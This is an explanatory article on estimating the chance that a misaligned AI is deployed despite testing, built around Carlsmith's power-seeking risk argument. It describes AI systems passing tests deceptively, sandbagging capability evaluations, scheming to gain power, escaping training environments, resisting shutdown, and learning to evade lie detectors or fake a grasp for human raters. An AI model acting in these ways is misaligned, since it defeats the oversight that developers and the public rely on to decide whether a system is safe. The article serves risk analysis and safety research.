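# Estimating the probability that AI misalignment goes undetected before high-stakes deployment

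## What is being estimated

The quantity being estimated is the probability that a misaligned AI system is deployed, despite testing, in a setting where mistakes cause serious harm. A system is misaligned if, in some situations it will encounter, it would pursue goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment is one of the faults that testers look for before release, and the developer must decide whether the test results are good enough to release the system on schedule.

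Forecasters of AI catastrophe often multiply the probabilities of several steps, one of which is that misalignment goes undetected before high-stakes deployment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, builds such an estimate from six premises. Carlsmith also notes that it is puzzling why anyone would deploy a misaligned AI. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than crash all the time. There are several explanations for why a misaligned AI might be deployed, and each requires estimating a different probability.

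### Misalignment

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from the system's objectives. Such behaviour tends to look competent, and he compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. A trading system that loses money because it mispredicted a share price has failed, but it is not misaligned, because its objective was the one its designers intended. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems, and he relies on the intuitive notion.

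Many kinds of misalignment would do harm without threatening human control of the future. Carlsmith imagines a system running an electrical grid that sends power only to town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted town B to get some too. That could hurt many people, but the system doesn't try to get more computing power or resist being disconnected, so engineers can shut it off. He worries instead about misaligned power-seeking, in which a system seeks power because it would help the system pursue objectives nobody meant it to have. Such a system might break out of a contained environment, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown.

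He confines the argument to what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, so a program that only writes a business plan on request does not count. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of having more power over people and things. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

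An APS system is "practically PS-misaligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would seek power in unintended ways on inputs it will in fact receive. Full PS-alignment is a much stricter standard, requiring no such behaviour on any input that the physics of our universe allows. The practical notion is the one that matters for harm, but its probability is awkward to estimate because it depends on where the system is deployed as well as on the system itself. The same model could be practically aligned as a tool in a locked-down laboratory and practically misaligned once it runs the company's servers.

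### Deployment and its stakes

Carlsmith considers a system deployed when it moves out of development and testing and into a position of real-world influence, even if it influences the world through people who follow its advice. He treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, but acknowledges that developers often extend a system's influence gradually.

A system's public release date is a poor guide to when high-stakes deployment begins, because companies often use their newest systems internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. One of their examples is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release. They argue that companies have weaker incentives to make a system safe for their own staff than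 for customers, and that an internal system might run with fewer safeguards and wider access, conceivably including permission to alter the training of its successors. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because companies publish so little about internal deployment.

The meaning of "deployment" varies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as decisions to release models, applications or services, though it observes that the most advanced systems are often used internally first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require reports on internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). This estimate should count internal use as deployment, because a misaligned system can do damage without being released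 to customers. A test run a week before the public launch may therefore be six months late, because the developer may already have been using the system internally.

A system can also become dangerous after it goes into use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) counts this as a deployment event, along with the case where a technology is already dangerous when it enters use. Humanity's loss of control afterwards could look much the same in both cases.

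Carlsmith counts failures as high-impact if they cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total across all the systems that misbehave. He estimates the direct cost of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, a fiftieth of that threshold. He gives at least as much weight to whether anyone can stop the harm. The damage from a plane crash is contained, but an engineered virus that escapes a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads, and he thinks a power-seeking system would be more like the virus. Critch and Krueger set a far higher threshold, conditions that the human species cannot survive, so a probability estimated for one threshold does not apply to the other.

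### Three different probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another thing holds. For example, the chance of rain given dark clouds is higher than the chance of rain on an average day. People overlook the condition more easily in AI testing than in this example.

Suppose a developer tests 100 finished systems, ten of them are misaligned, and the tests find six of the ten. The chance that a system is misaligned is then 10%, and if a system is misaligned, the chance that testing misses it is 40%. The chance that the developer deploys a misaligned system is a third quantity, which also depends on what the developer does after testing. If it deploys all four of the misaligned systems that testing missed and scraps the six that were caught, the chance is 4%. If it also deploys three of those six, the chance is 7%.

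So someone who says "there is a 40% chance of missing it" and someone who says "there is a 4% chance of it getting out" may agree about everything.

### Three routes into the world

A developer may deploy a misaligned system in good faith because testers did not detect the misalignment. A developer may also deploy the system knowingly, without adequately repairing a problem the testers found, perhaps because a rival is close behind or because managers expect the trouble to stay small. Or the system can gain outside influence before anyone releases it, for instance by breaking out of its training environment. Carlsmith calls this last case "unintentional deployment".

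*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* contains an earlier breakdown of the same possibilities, as a series of questions about the developers of a system that humanity would not survive. The first is whether a single team was responsible for the system. If so, the next questions are whether the team failed to recognise how powerful the system was or would become, whether it failed to recognise the misalignment, and whether the system was deployed without its permission. If the answer to all three is no, the team deployed the system voluntarily. The category of deployment without permission is broader than Carlsmith's example of a breakout. It includes staff releasing a system by accident, hackers or soldiers stealing it, and a system acquiring its own deployment as a goal and finding a way to bring it about.

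The main reason to distinguish these routes is that they need different remedies. Better tests reduce undetected deployment, but they don't stop a company from reading the results and deploying the system anyway. They can even give the system a chance to break out, since it has to run while people test it.

The line between undetected and knowing deployment is blurry. Test results seldom give a definite yes or no, and a developer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of misalignment and deploys anyway falls between the two. Carlsmith faced the same difficulty in defining whether power-seeking is "unintended" when a designer expects it and deploys the system anyway. He counts it as unintended and admits that the choice is not particularly principled. The choice is still sensible, because otherwise the argument would exclude knowing deployment by definition.

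### Hiding, and failing on new inputs

Tests can miss misalignment for two reasons. A system may hide its aims, behaving well because it recognises what the testers want and benefits from providing it. Or it may behave well without pretence and go wrong only when it meets inputs in deployment that the testers never tried.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the first possibility. He defines a "schemer" as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the chance of this at about 25%, conditional on the model being somewhat better than human, pursuing goals coherently, understanding its own situation and having been trained with standard methods. The 25% is the chance that training produces a schemer, not the chance that tests fail to detect one, though he argues that schemers would be hard to detect because they would pretend on the tests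 meant to reveal their motives. He also warns against assuming that a schemer waits until "deployment", since a model can escape human control while still in training, and a developer can go on modifying a model that already has users.

Something close to hiding can arise without planning. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes how Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating in it. Ofria then randomised the test inputs to make the environment harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, which let some of them avoid deletion.

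Failure on new inputs is simpler. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studied agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursue the wrong goal. In the best-known case, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right. In another environment, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting every key after the experimenters reversed the ratio, even though only half of the keys were useful.

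Watching those agents on the training levels could not have exposed the problem, because "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same moves there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) makes the general point that several goals can be consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only when the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) likewise separates this from capability misgeneralization, where a system acts incompetently in an unfamiliar setting.

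*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and nobody can yet show conclusively that the systems in these examples learned a goal in the relevant sense. The review also notes that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that has a badly wrong goal and has lost competence, so the remaining concern is systems that have such a goal but stay competent.

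Testing on a wider range of inputs helps detect failures that appear only on new inputs. For example, moving the coin shows at once that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it. Wider testing may not expose a system that recognises when it is being tested, because such a system could pass the additional tests too.

### A formula

The undetected and knowing routes fit into one line:

chance of deploying a misaligned system = m × [(1 − d) × a + d × k]

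Here m is the chance that the system is misaligned. The detection rate, d, is the chance that pre-deployment testing reveals misalignment in a system that has it, so 1 − d is the chance that testing misses it. The variable a is the chance that the developer deploys a system that passes, and k is the chance that the developer deploys a system whose misalignment the tests revealed, without adequately repairing it. The first product inside the brackets is for the undetected route, and the second is for the knowing route.

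This split is an illustration made for this reference, and it simplifies a good deal. It covers one system and one decision, and it treats testing as giving a clear result. It also uses the same d for systems that hide their misalignment and systems that merely fail on new inputs, though the two may have very different chances of getting caught. The value of a depends on what counts as deployment. A company that uses a model internally without releasing it to the public has deployed it, so a will usually be higher than the share of models that reach customers.

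Neither a nor k covers the unintentional route. A system that escapes during testing or is stolen from the developer's servers never reaches the decision they describe, so any estimate of the total has to add the chance of those cases separately.

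## How Carlsmith's argument treats deployment despite testing

Carlsmith builds his estimate from six premises about what will happen by 2070, none of which is a variable in that formula. He splits the chance that someone deploys a misaligned system despite testing across two of the premises, so his figure for this step is easy to misquote.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's credence (degree of belief) in each premise is conditional on all the earlier premises, so he can multiply the credences together. The right-hand column shows the running product.

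| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
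| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Aligned" in premise 3 means practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures our civilisation could realistically reach.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. He doesn't think he worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that starts with the escape of a system nobody wanted to deploy.

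In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, so we can't tell how much of the increase concerns deployment. If he had become certain of premises 1 and 2 and changed nothing else, his estimate would be 9.9%. If he had only raised premise 3 from 40% to 80%, it would be 10.3%. Either a belief that powerful AI is coming sooner or a more pessimistic view of alignment could therefore account for nearly all of the increase.

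### Where the deployment step sits

In Premise 3, Carlsmith compares the difficulty of building an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed with the difficulty of building one that sometimes would, but that still looks attractive enough to deploy. He adds that a system can count as misaligned here "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this".

Carlsmith uses furniture to explain "incentive" in premise 2. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Premise 3 is like the further claim that fire-resistant tables are much harder to make than flammable ones that look fine in the showroom. It includes no estimate of how often testing would catch a misaligned system before deployment.

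Premise 3 could be true without anyone deploying a misaligned system, because developers might all wait until they had managed the harder task of building an aligned one. Even if the premise is false, one careless company could deploy a misaligned system after skipping safety work it could easily have done. So the 40% for premise 3 is neither the probability that testing misses misalignment nor the probability that a misaligned system is deployed.

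Premise 4 concerns systems that are already deployed, so somebody must first have built a misaligned system, tested it and put it to use. Carlsmith gives none of these events its own probability, but he discusses them in his comments on premise 4. He thinks that if premises 2 and 3 hold, developers are probably building misaligned systems that at least some of them find tempting to use, and he expects the less responsible developers to start using such systems despite the risk. His 65% for premise 4 therefore has to cover the decision to deploy, the size of the damage and the world's failure to respond to earlier warnings.

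His figures do imply a minimum probability of deployment. If APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them (premises 1 and 2), the chance that premises 3 and 4 both hold is 40% × 65% = 26%. Premise 4 can't hold unless someone has deployed a misaligned APS system, so under those conditions the chance of such a deployment by 2070 is at least 26%. His own estimate could be much higher, since a misaligned system might be deployed and do less than $1 trillion of damage. The 26% also covers the whole world over several decades, so it can't be compared with the chance that one company's tests miss a problem in one model.

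### Deployment as a decision

Carlsmith supposes that a system is practically PS-misaligned and asks why anyone would choose to deploy it. He answers that the choice depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment, and on the benefits and drawbacks they care about if it turns out to be aligned or misaligned. For simplicity he treats the decision-makers as a single mind, and he says that real ones need not calculate like this at all.

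Suppose, using made-up numbers, that deploying an aligned system would gain a company 10 compared with holding back, and deploying a misaligned one would lose it 90. The company then expects to gain from deploying if it puts the chance of misalignment below 10%. If outsiders bear two-thirds of the harm, the company's own loss falls to 30 and the threshold rises to 25%. If a rival would also take business worth 5 while the company waited, the threshold rises to 37.5%.

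Testing affects this calculation only by changing the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment. A worrying test result that raises the estimate from 2% to 8% does not change the decision, even for the company that bears all the harm. Better tests would prevent more bad deployments if companies were also less willing to gamble.

How accurate is that estimate likely to be? Carlsmith lists several things that matter:

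- how much effort the developers put into gathering evidence, and how good their tools are
- how well they can predict and control the situations the system will meet in use, and how closely those resemble the tests
- whether the system deceives or manipulates the people testing it
- how much experience they have had with alignment problems, and how prominent such problems are in the field
- how well they reason in general

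Only some of these concern the tests themselves. A developer with excellent tests could still be wrong because its customers use the system in a way it didn't foresee, or because its staff have never seen an alignment failure and so don't take an odd result seriously.

Carlsmith lists several benefits of deployment, including profit, power, prestige, help with problems such as disease, the thrill of scientific progress, and keeping up with a competitor or deploying first. Even a misaligned system can provide some of these. A company might make money from it for a while before anything goes wrong, or might expect to contain the trouble. The drawbacks include lost sales, lawsuits, regulation, damage to the company's reputation, harm to the decision-makers and their families, and harm to everyone else, to the extent that the decision-makers care about it.

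So a company can know that its system is probably misaligned and still deploy it, without misjudging its own interests. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where emitters don't bear the full social cost. He sees a limit to the comparison, because a large enough AI failure would hurt the people who caused it, perhaps immediately.

The risk also depends on how many developers are deciding whether to deploy. As more organisations become able to build APS systems, Carlsmith expects more variety in how cautious they are, and it takes only one overconfident or reckless developer to put a misaligned system into use. If 100 developers each had an independent 1% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 63%. Carlsmith notes that developers who use the same methods will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the chance of at least one failure lower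 than this, though failures would come in groups. An anonymous reviewer of the report thought the climate comparison misleading because far fewer organisations will be able to build an APS system than can emit carbon. That seems right for the first few years after such systems appear, but it becomes less convincing over the decades to 2070 unless something stops the methods from spreading.

### Failures before and after deployment

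Carlsmith uses "bad inputs" to mean inputs on which a system seeks power in unintended ways. A misaligned system may receive some during training and testing, or it may not receive one until after deployment. Other things equal, it is better for the failure to happen before deployment, because developers control the system more closely then. Some tests are meant to provoke such failures.

An early failure helps only if someone notices it. A system that deceives its testers to get deployed is already seeking power in an unintended way, so by Carlsmith's definitions it has failed before deployment, and he expects it to keep seeking power afterwards. He also expects misaligned systems to make fewer visible mistakes as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, unless detection methods improve too. A falling number of incidents in testing is therefore hard to interpret,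 because newer systems might be better aligned or just better at avoiding notice.

If a system hides nothing and fails only on new inputs, developers can reduce the risk by making tests resemble real use. But Carlsmith points out that a deployed system has more influence on the world than a system under test. A sophisticated system might recognise this difference, and testers can't remove it without giving the system the influence they are deciding whether to grant.

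### The clever chimpanzees

Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful and behave well in testing. He thinks their usefulness is one of the main reasons to expect misaligned systems to be deployed. He doesn't expect anyone to knowingly deploy a system that is obviously useless. For example, few house-cleaning robots would be in use if they kept killing people's cats.

He explains this with an analogy. Suppose scientists engineer a new species of chimpanzee that is much cleverer than humans. At first they keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for doing small intellectual tasks. The chimps can clearly design vaccines, invent clean energy technology, cure cancers and devise winning strategies for businesses, armies and politicians, and they will do so if the rewards are right. But they don't care about helping humans for its own sake, and would seize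 power in some circumstances, such as if it got them more food.

Carlsmith uses intelligent chimps as an analogy for AI systems, and he thinks it would become increasingly hard to keep the chimps in the laboratory. In a new pandemic, there would be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Some people would use them to win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refused to use them would lose to these competitors. Even if the chimps cooperated at first, people would consult them in more and more places, and the chimps would eventually be in situations where seizing power would serve their goals.

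Everyone in this story knows, or could know, what the chimps are like, and uses them anyway. In the last section's formula, the chance of deployment after a warning (k) is high, so even a perfect detection rate (d) would not prevent the outcome. People also extend the chimps' influence in many small steps, each of which looks reasonable, so there may never be a single decision about whether to release them.

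The analogy is good evidence that people would be tempted to use the dangerous chimps, but it doesn't show how likely the situation is, because Carlsmith stipulates that the chimps would seize power given the chance. It also leaves out the option of safer chimps. If scientists could breed equally clever chimps with no interest in power for slightly more money, most people would presumably use those. The pressure to use the dangerous ones is strong only if the safe ones are much harder to produce, which is why his third premise is about relative difficulty.

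### Why 40%

Carlsmith is fairly confident that full PS-alignment will be very difficult. Developers train their systems by selecting for good scores on some measure of behaviour, which gives them little direct control over the goals the systems end up with. If premise 3 were about full alignment, his credence would presumably be well above 40%. He finds practical alignment much harder to judge, since a developer can achieve it without getting the system's goals exactly right.

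People routinely manage others whose goals differ from their own. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Bob's employer doesn't need to change what he wants, only to pay him, keep him away from the company bank account, and rely on the law to deter theft. Developers could similarly limit an AI system's options and shape its incentives, or build systems that are narrowly specialised or care only about the short term. Carlsmith thinks training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe might also help a lot. But these safeguards depend on the limits of Bob's abilities. If he is a good enough hacker, he can get into the bank account, and his employer may not find out.

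Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that misaligned systems will be attractive to deploy. A system could pass testing by pretending to be aligned, but he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour. The system has to care about what happens after deployment, gain enough from being deployed, and avoid detection by people who will probably be looking for deception. If a system isn't successfully deceiving anyone, he expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems before deployment. And if the developers remain unsure about a system, the prospect of lawsuits, regulation, public anger or personal harm makes it less attractive to deploy.

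Carlsmith's 40% isn't much lower because successful deception is only one way for a misaligned system to look attractive to deploy. He thinks decision-makers may be wrong about how well they can predict or control a very profitable system. Others may know that a system is or could be misaligned and deploy it anyway, because of competition or because most of the harm would fall on other people. Misalignment goes undetected in the first case but not in the second, and the 40% doesn't show how much each contributes.

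An estimate of premise 4 risks counting some reasons for optimism twice. Carlsmith says premise 4 might be false partly because developers have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar failure, including regulation, market pressure and concern for their own safety. He has already used much the same incentives to keep premise 3 down to 40%. Premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, so its probability should be estimated for a world where misaligned systems are attractive to deploy despite regulators. Some further discount is still reasonable, because developers might not deploy a system even if doing so is attractive, and because Carlsmith's other reasons for doubting premise 4 aren't repeats. The main one is that warning shots, meaning visible failures in weaker systems, may prompt a response in time.

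### Why the appendix has 35%

Breaking an argument into many steps can distort the overall probability, so Carlsmith checked his estimate with a three-premise version. Its premises are that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%), and that deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith hasn't changed his mind about premise 3 of the longer argument, although the second premise here is worded almost the same way and has a lower probability.

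The 40% estimate, unlike the 35% one, is conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith explains in a footnote that without such incentives, it is harder for a misaligned system to count as superficially attractive.

It is possible to work out what he must think about a world without those incentives. He gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so the 35% should be an average of the two cases:

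0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%

This gives x = 15%. Carlsmith uses round numbers, so x could easily be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Even so, by his figures premise 3 is much less likely when there is less to gain from APS systems. The engineering could be equally hard in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from how attractive the systems are to deploy. It is therefore a mistake to read the 40% as a measure of how hard alignment is.

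### Proposals to split premise 3

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive probability model, and participants in a workshop on it had trouble with premise 3. They took it to mean that alignment is hard enough for at least one APS system to be misaligned, and for any given deployed system to have a reasonable chance of being misaligned. On that reading, each step of the argument follows logically, but cautious developers might have aligned systems while reckless ones have misaligned systems. To estimate premise 4, a forecaster then has to average over worlds where aligned systems help with defence, where warning shots have already led to a strong response, and where every system is misaligned.

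Several participants wanted to split the premise into the likelihood that someone builds misaligned APS systems (3a) and the difficulty of building aligned ones (3b). They also pointed out that the original model didn't show clearly enough how detecting misalignment would affect whether developers deploy a system.

The split would help, but it wouldn't isolate the deployment step, because 3a and 3b are both about building. A forecaster would still need the detection rate and an estimate of what developers do with the results. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned system, and each deploys anything that passes its tests. The first detects misalignment 40% of the time and never deploys a system it knows is misaligned. The second detects it 80% of the time and deploys half of the systems it catches. Both have a 30% chance of deploying a misaligned system. If both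 raise their detection rate by 20 percentage points, the first developer's chance falls to 20%, but the second's falls only to 25%, even though it now detects every misaligned system. A single number for the whole step hides this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between better tests and stricter rules about acting on the results.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report, thought its account of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and gave too little weight to biases. Carlsmith does mention how well decision-makers reason and the thrill of scientific progress, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. It still matters, because people who have spent a year on a system and want to launch it may read an ambiguous test result as reassuring and deploy the system when their own standards should have ruled it out.

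Nanda also suggested making warning shots a separate variable. In Carlsmith's version, they are one of several reasons for the 35% chance that premise 4 is false. A forecaster who sees a warning shot therefore has no obvious probability to change. It makes misalignment look more likely, which raises the probability of premise 3, but it could also lead to stricter rules, which would lower the probability of premise 4. With a separate variable, the forecaster could estimate how likely warning shots are and how likely people are to act on them.

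A third reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected that the premises leave out systems that get deployed without being superficially attractive. Carlsmith acknowledges the gap and describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds.

### Later versions

In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith announced that he had cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. His total estimate of the risk in the shorter version is still above 10% by 2070.

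The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the collection's editors, has criticised a different part of the argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that certain mathematical results fail to establish that agents with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, fewer systems will be misaligned in the way that worries Carlsmith, and the overall estimate falls. But his criticism doesn't help us estimate how often tests would catch the misaligned systems.

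In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). He gave no time frame or breakdown by premise, so the number can't be read as an update of his 2022 estimate, which covered only catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070.

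In the post, Carlsmith worries about developers who can't tell whether a system is safe and about developers who go ahead regardless. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else will build it otherwise. In his 2021 framework, building it before someone else did was one item in a list of benefits. He also expects that humans will have to rely on AI systems for much of the safety research, while finding their output harder and harder to evaluate.

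The 2021 figures appear to be the last credences Joe Carlsmith has published for each premise. The posts listed on his Substack from November 2025 to April 2026 cover subjects such as AI constitutions and how human-like an AI's motives need to be, and none has a title about revised credences.

Carlsmith has since changed how he divides up the problem. His March 2026 post, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress (learning how to make advanced systems safe), risk evaluation (judging how dangerous they are) and capability restraint (holding back development when necessary). This is close to the separation that the workshop participants wanted. Better risk evaluation should raise the detection rate, and more restraint should make deployment after a warning less likely. Restraint matches the variable k only loosely, because it can mean not building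 the system at all, which leaves nothing to test.

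## Reasons for a high estimate

People who expect developers to deploy misaligned systems usually doubt that risk evaluation will work well enough, which implies a low detection rate (d). Some also doubt that anyone would respond sensibly to a warning, which implies a high chance of deployment after one (k). Some arguments for a low detection rate assume that the system plans around its testers, but others would apply even to a system that doesn't know testers exist.

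### A reason to pass the tests

If a system has goals its developers didn't intend, knows it is being tested, and would gain influence by being deployed, its best strategy is to pass the tests. An aligned system would pass too, so good behaviour in the tests does little to distinguish the two. Carlsmith points out that engineers rarely face this problem. Planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous, but they don't try to look safer than they are. He thinks the closest comparison may be computer security, where people have to anticipate an adversary's strategies.

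A clean test record can be weak evidence that a system is aligned. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 70 are aligned, 20 are misaligned without hiding it, and 10 are misaligned and hide it perfectly. Each of the 20 has a 50% chance of passing any one test, so after ten independent tests almost all of them have failed at least once. The 70 aligned systems and the 10 deceptive ones have passed every test, so one in eight of the systems with a clean record is misaligned. Another hundred tests of the same kind would not change that fraction. The testers have caught two-thirds of the misaligned systems and can't catch the rest without a test that the deceptive ones fail.

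The weakness is one-sided, since a system that fails a well-designed test has still given its developers strong evidence of a problem.

Carlsmith expects a sophisticated system to understand what testers are looking for, whether or not it cares about what they care about. It would have reason to show how useful it is and to convince people that it shares their goals. It might even appeal to their conscience about how they treat it, and he thinks some of these appeals could be legitimate. Developers will know that deception is possible and will probably see crude versions of it first, but catching those, like catching a child's lies, is poor practice for catching a system much cleverer than they are. A deceptive system would also benefit if developers believed they had already solved this problem.

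In a 2017 experiment, negotiating programs learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later concede it. Nobody had designed them to deceive. However, they were deceiving an opponent in a bargaining game, which is very different from deceiving the people who decide whether to deploy them.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes traps from "honest tests". A trap fools the system into thinking it can get away with bad behaviour, and an advanced system might recognise it. An honest test makes revealing its goals actually the system's best option. Such a test should work on a system that only wants a high score in its current round of training, because that system will behave badly if offered a high score for doing so.

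Offering a reward works less reliably on a schemer, because the testers don't know what it wants. They could let it use a secure computing cluster however it liked, but it might want something the cluster can't provide, or expect to get far more by waiting. It would also have to believe an offer from people who sometimes set traps for it.

Scheming could also distort tests of ability. Carlsmith worries about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A developer might then misjudge both what the model wants and what it can do, and use light safeguards because the model did badly on a hacking test.

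All this requires a system that has long-term goals, gains from being deployed and is skilled at deception. These requirements made Carlsmith doubt how common such systems would be. If any of them is missing, ordinary tests become much more informative. Carlsmith also notes that catching a schemer would give people evidence to warn others with and a system to study, so schemers might avoid misbehaving until they are very confident of getting away with it. That would make them harder to catch, but it would also limit the harm they do in the meantime.

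### What the 25% measures

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model would be scheming, meaning that it performs well in training "in substantial part" to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. The estimate applies only to capable, goal-directed models that understand their situation. Carlsmith assumes that developers use standard methods, training a model first to predict data and then with human feedback, on varied real-world tasks that take a long time to complete. He also assumes that nobody has interpretability tools, which are used to understand a model's internal reasoning, strong enough to detect or prevent scheming. He says he is "just pulling a number from my gut" and has built no quantitative model.

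His basic reason for concern is that many different goals could lead to scheming. If doing well in training is a good route to power, a model that wants to prove theorems for the next thousand years has a reason to do well, and so does one that wants to make paperclips. The goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might give a model a long-term goal by accident, and the model might start scheming once it understood its situation. Or training might push a model towards such a goal because that is an easy way to raise its score.

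The next section covers Carlsmith's doubts about several of these steps. He thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models. He also thinks developers might lower it by training on shorter tasks, or by searching harder for bad goals before a model understands its situation.

The 25% isn't an estimate of premise 3 (alignment difficulty), which compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. Premise 3 could hold in a world with no schemers, since a misaligned system can look attractive to deploy for reasons other than scheming. Carlsmith says that developers could in principle make even a schemer practically PS-aligned by controlling its abilities, options and incentives so that it never seeks power on the inputs it receives.

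His estimate is the chance that training produces a schemer, which is also different from the chance that tests miss a misaligned model. Suppose developers train 100 models that meet his conditions, and 25 are schemers and 30 are misaligned in some other way. If the tests catch 5 of the schemers and 24 of the others, they miss 26 of the 55 misaligned models, or 47%. A better method might catch 20 of the schemers and the same 24 others, and so miss only 11, or 20%. The chance that training produces a schemer is 25% in both cases.

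### What tests leave out

Testers can miss misalignment even when a system is not deceptive, as the CoinRun agents showed. One reason is that tests cover far fewer inputs than deployment does. If a system fails on one input in a million, a test with 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Once deployed, the same system would fail about ten times a day if it handled ten million inputs daily.

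More testing helps with rare inputs, but not much with conditions that testers can't reproduce. Carlsmith points out that the world changes after deployment, partly because of what the system does, and that the system may gain knowledge and abilities while in use.

He offers human evolution as a possible parallel. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like sex and status rather than a desire to pass on genes. For most of our history, acting on those desires also tended to pass on genes, but contraception now lets people have sex without reproducing. An observer of our ancestors could not easily have told which goal they had, because the two goals had not yet led to different behaviour.

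Deception makes misalignment harder to detect. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the example, which Carlsmith repeats, of an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is currently close to factoring it. Testers can't produce those factors, so they could test the AI for years and see nothing wrong.

The argument from untested inputs doesn't assume that kind of deliberate waiting. The system only has to stay competent in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. It doesn't have to care about the future or know that anyone is testing it. This makes it easy to believe that tests will miss some faults. It is harder to conclude that those faults would lead to catastrophe, because an agent that runs past a coin is harmless. For the harm that worries Carlsmith, the new conditions also have to lead the system to seek power.

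### Training away the visible faults

Carlsmith worries that training a system until a fault disappears, the obvious response when testers find one, can remove the evidence of the fault without removing its cause. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. The training may even help it learn which lies those are.

Suppose a system tells 100 lies a week and the developers' lie detector catches 80 of them. They then train the system until the detector catches none. The system may have become honest, or it may now tell only the kinds of lie that the detector misses, and the detector would catch none in either case. Developers would learn more from a second detector that they had never used in training, provided it didn't miss the same kinds of lie.

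Misalignment can go undetected even when the system has no plan to fool anyone. Carlsmith describes an AI that learned a grasping task from human feedback. It moved its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object, because the people giving feedback rewarded what looked like a grasp. Charles Ofria's simulated organisms also got past his filter without any foresight.

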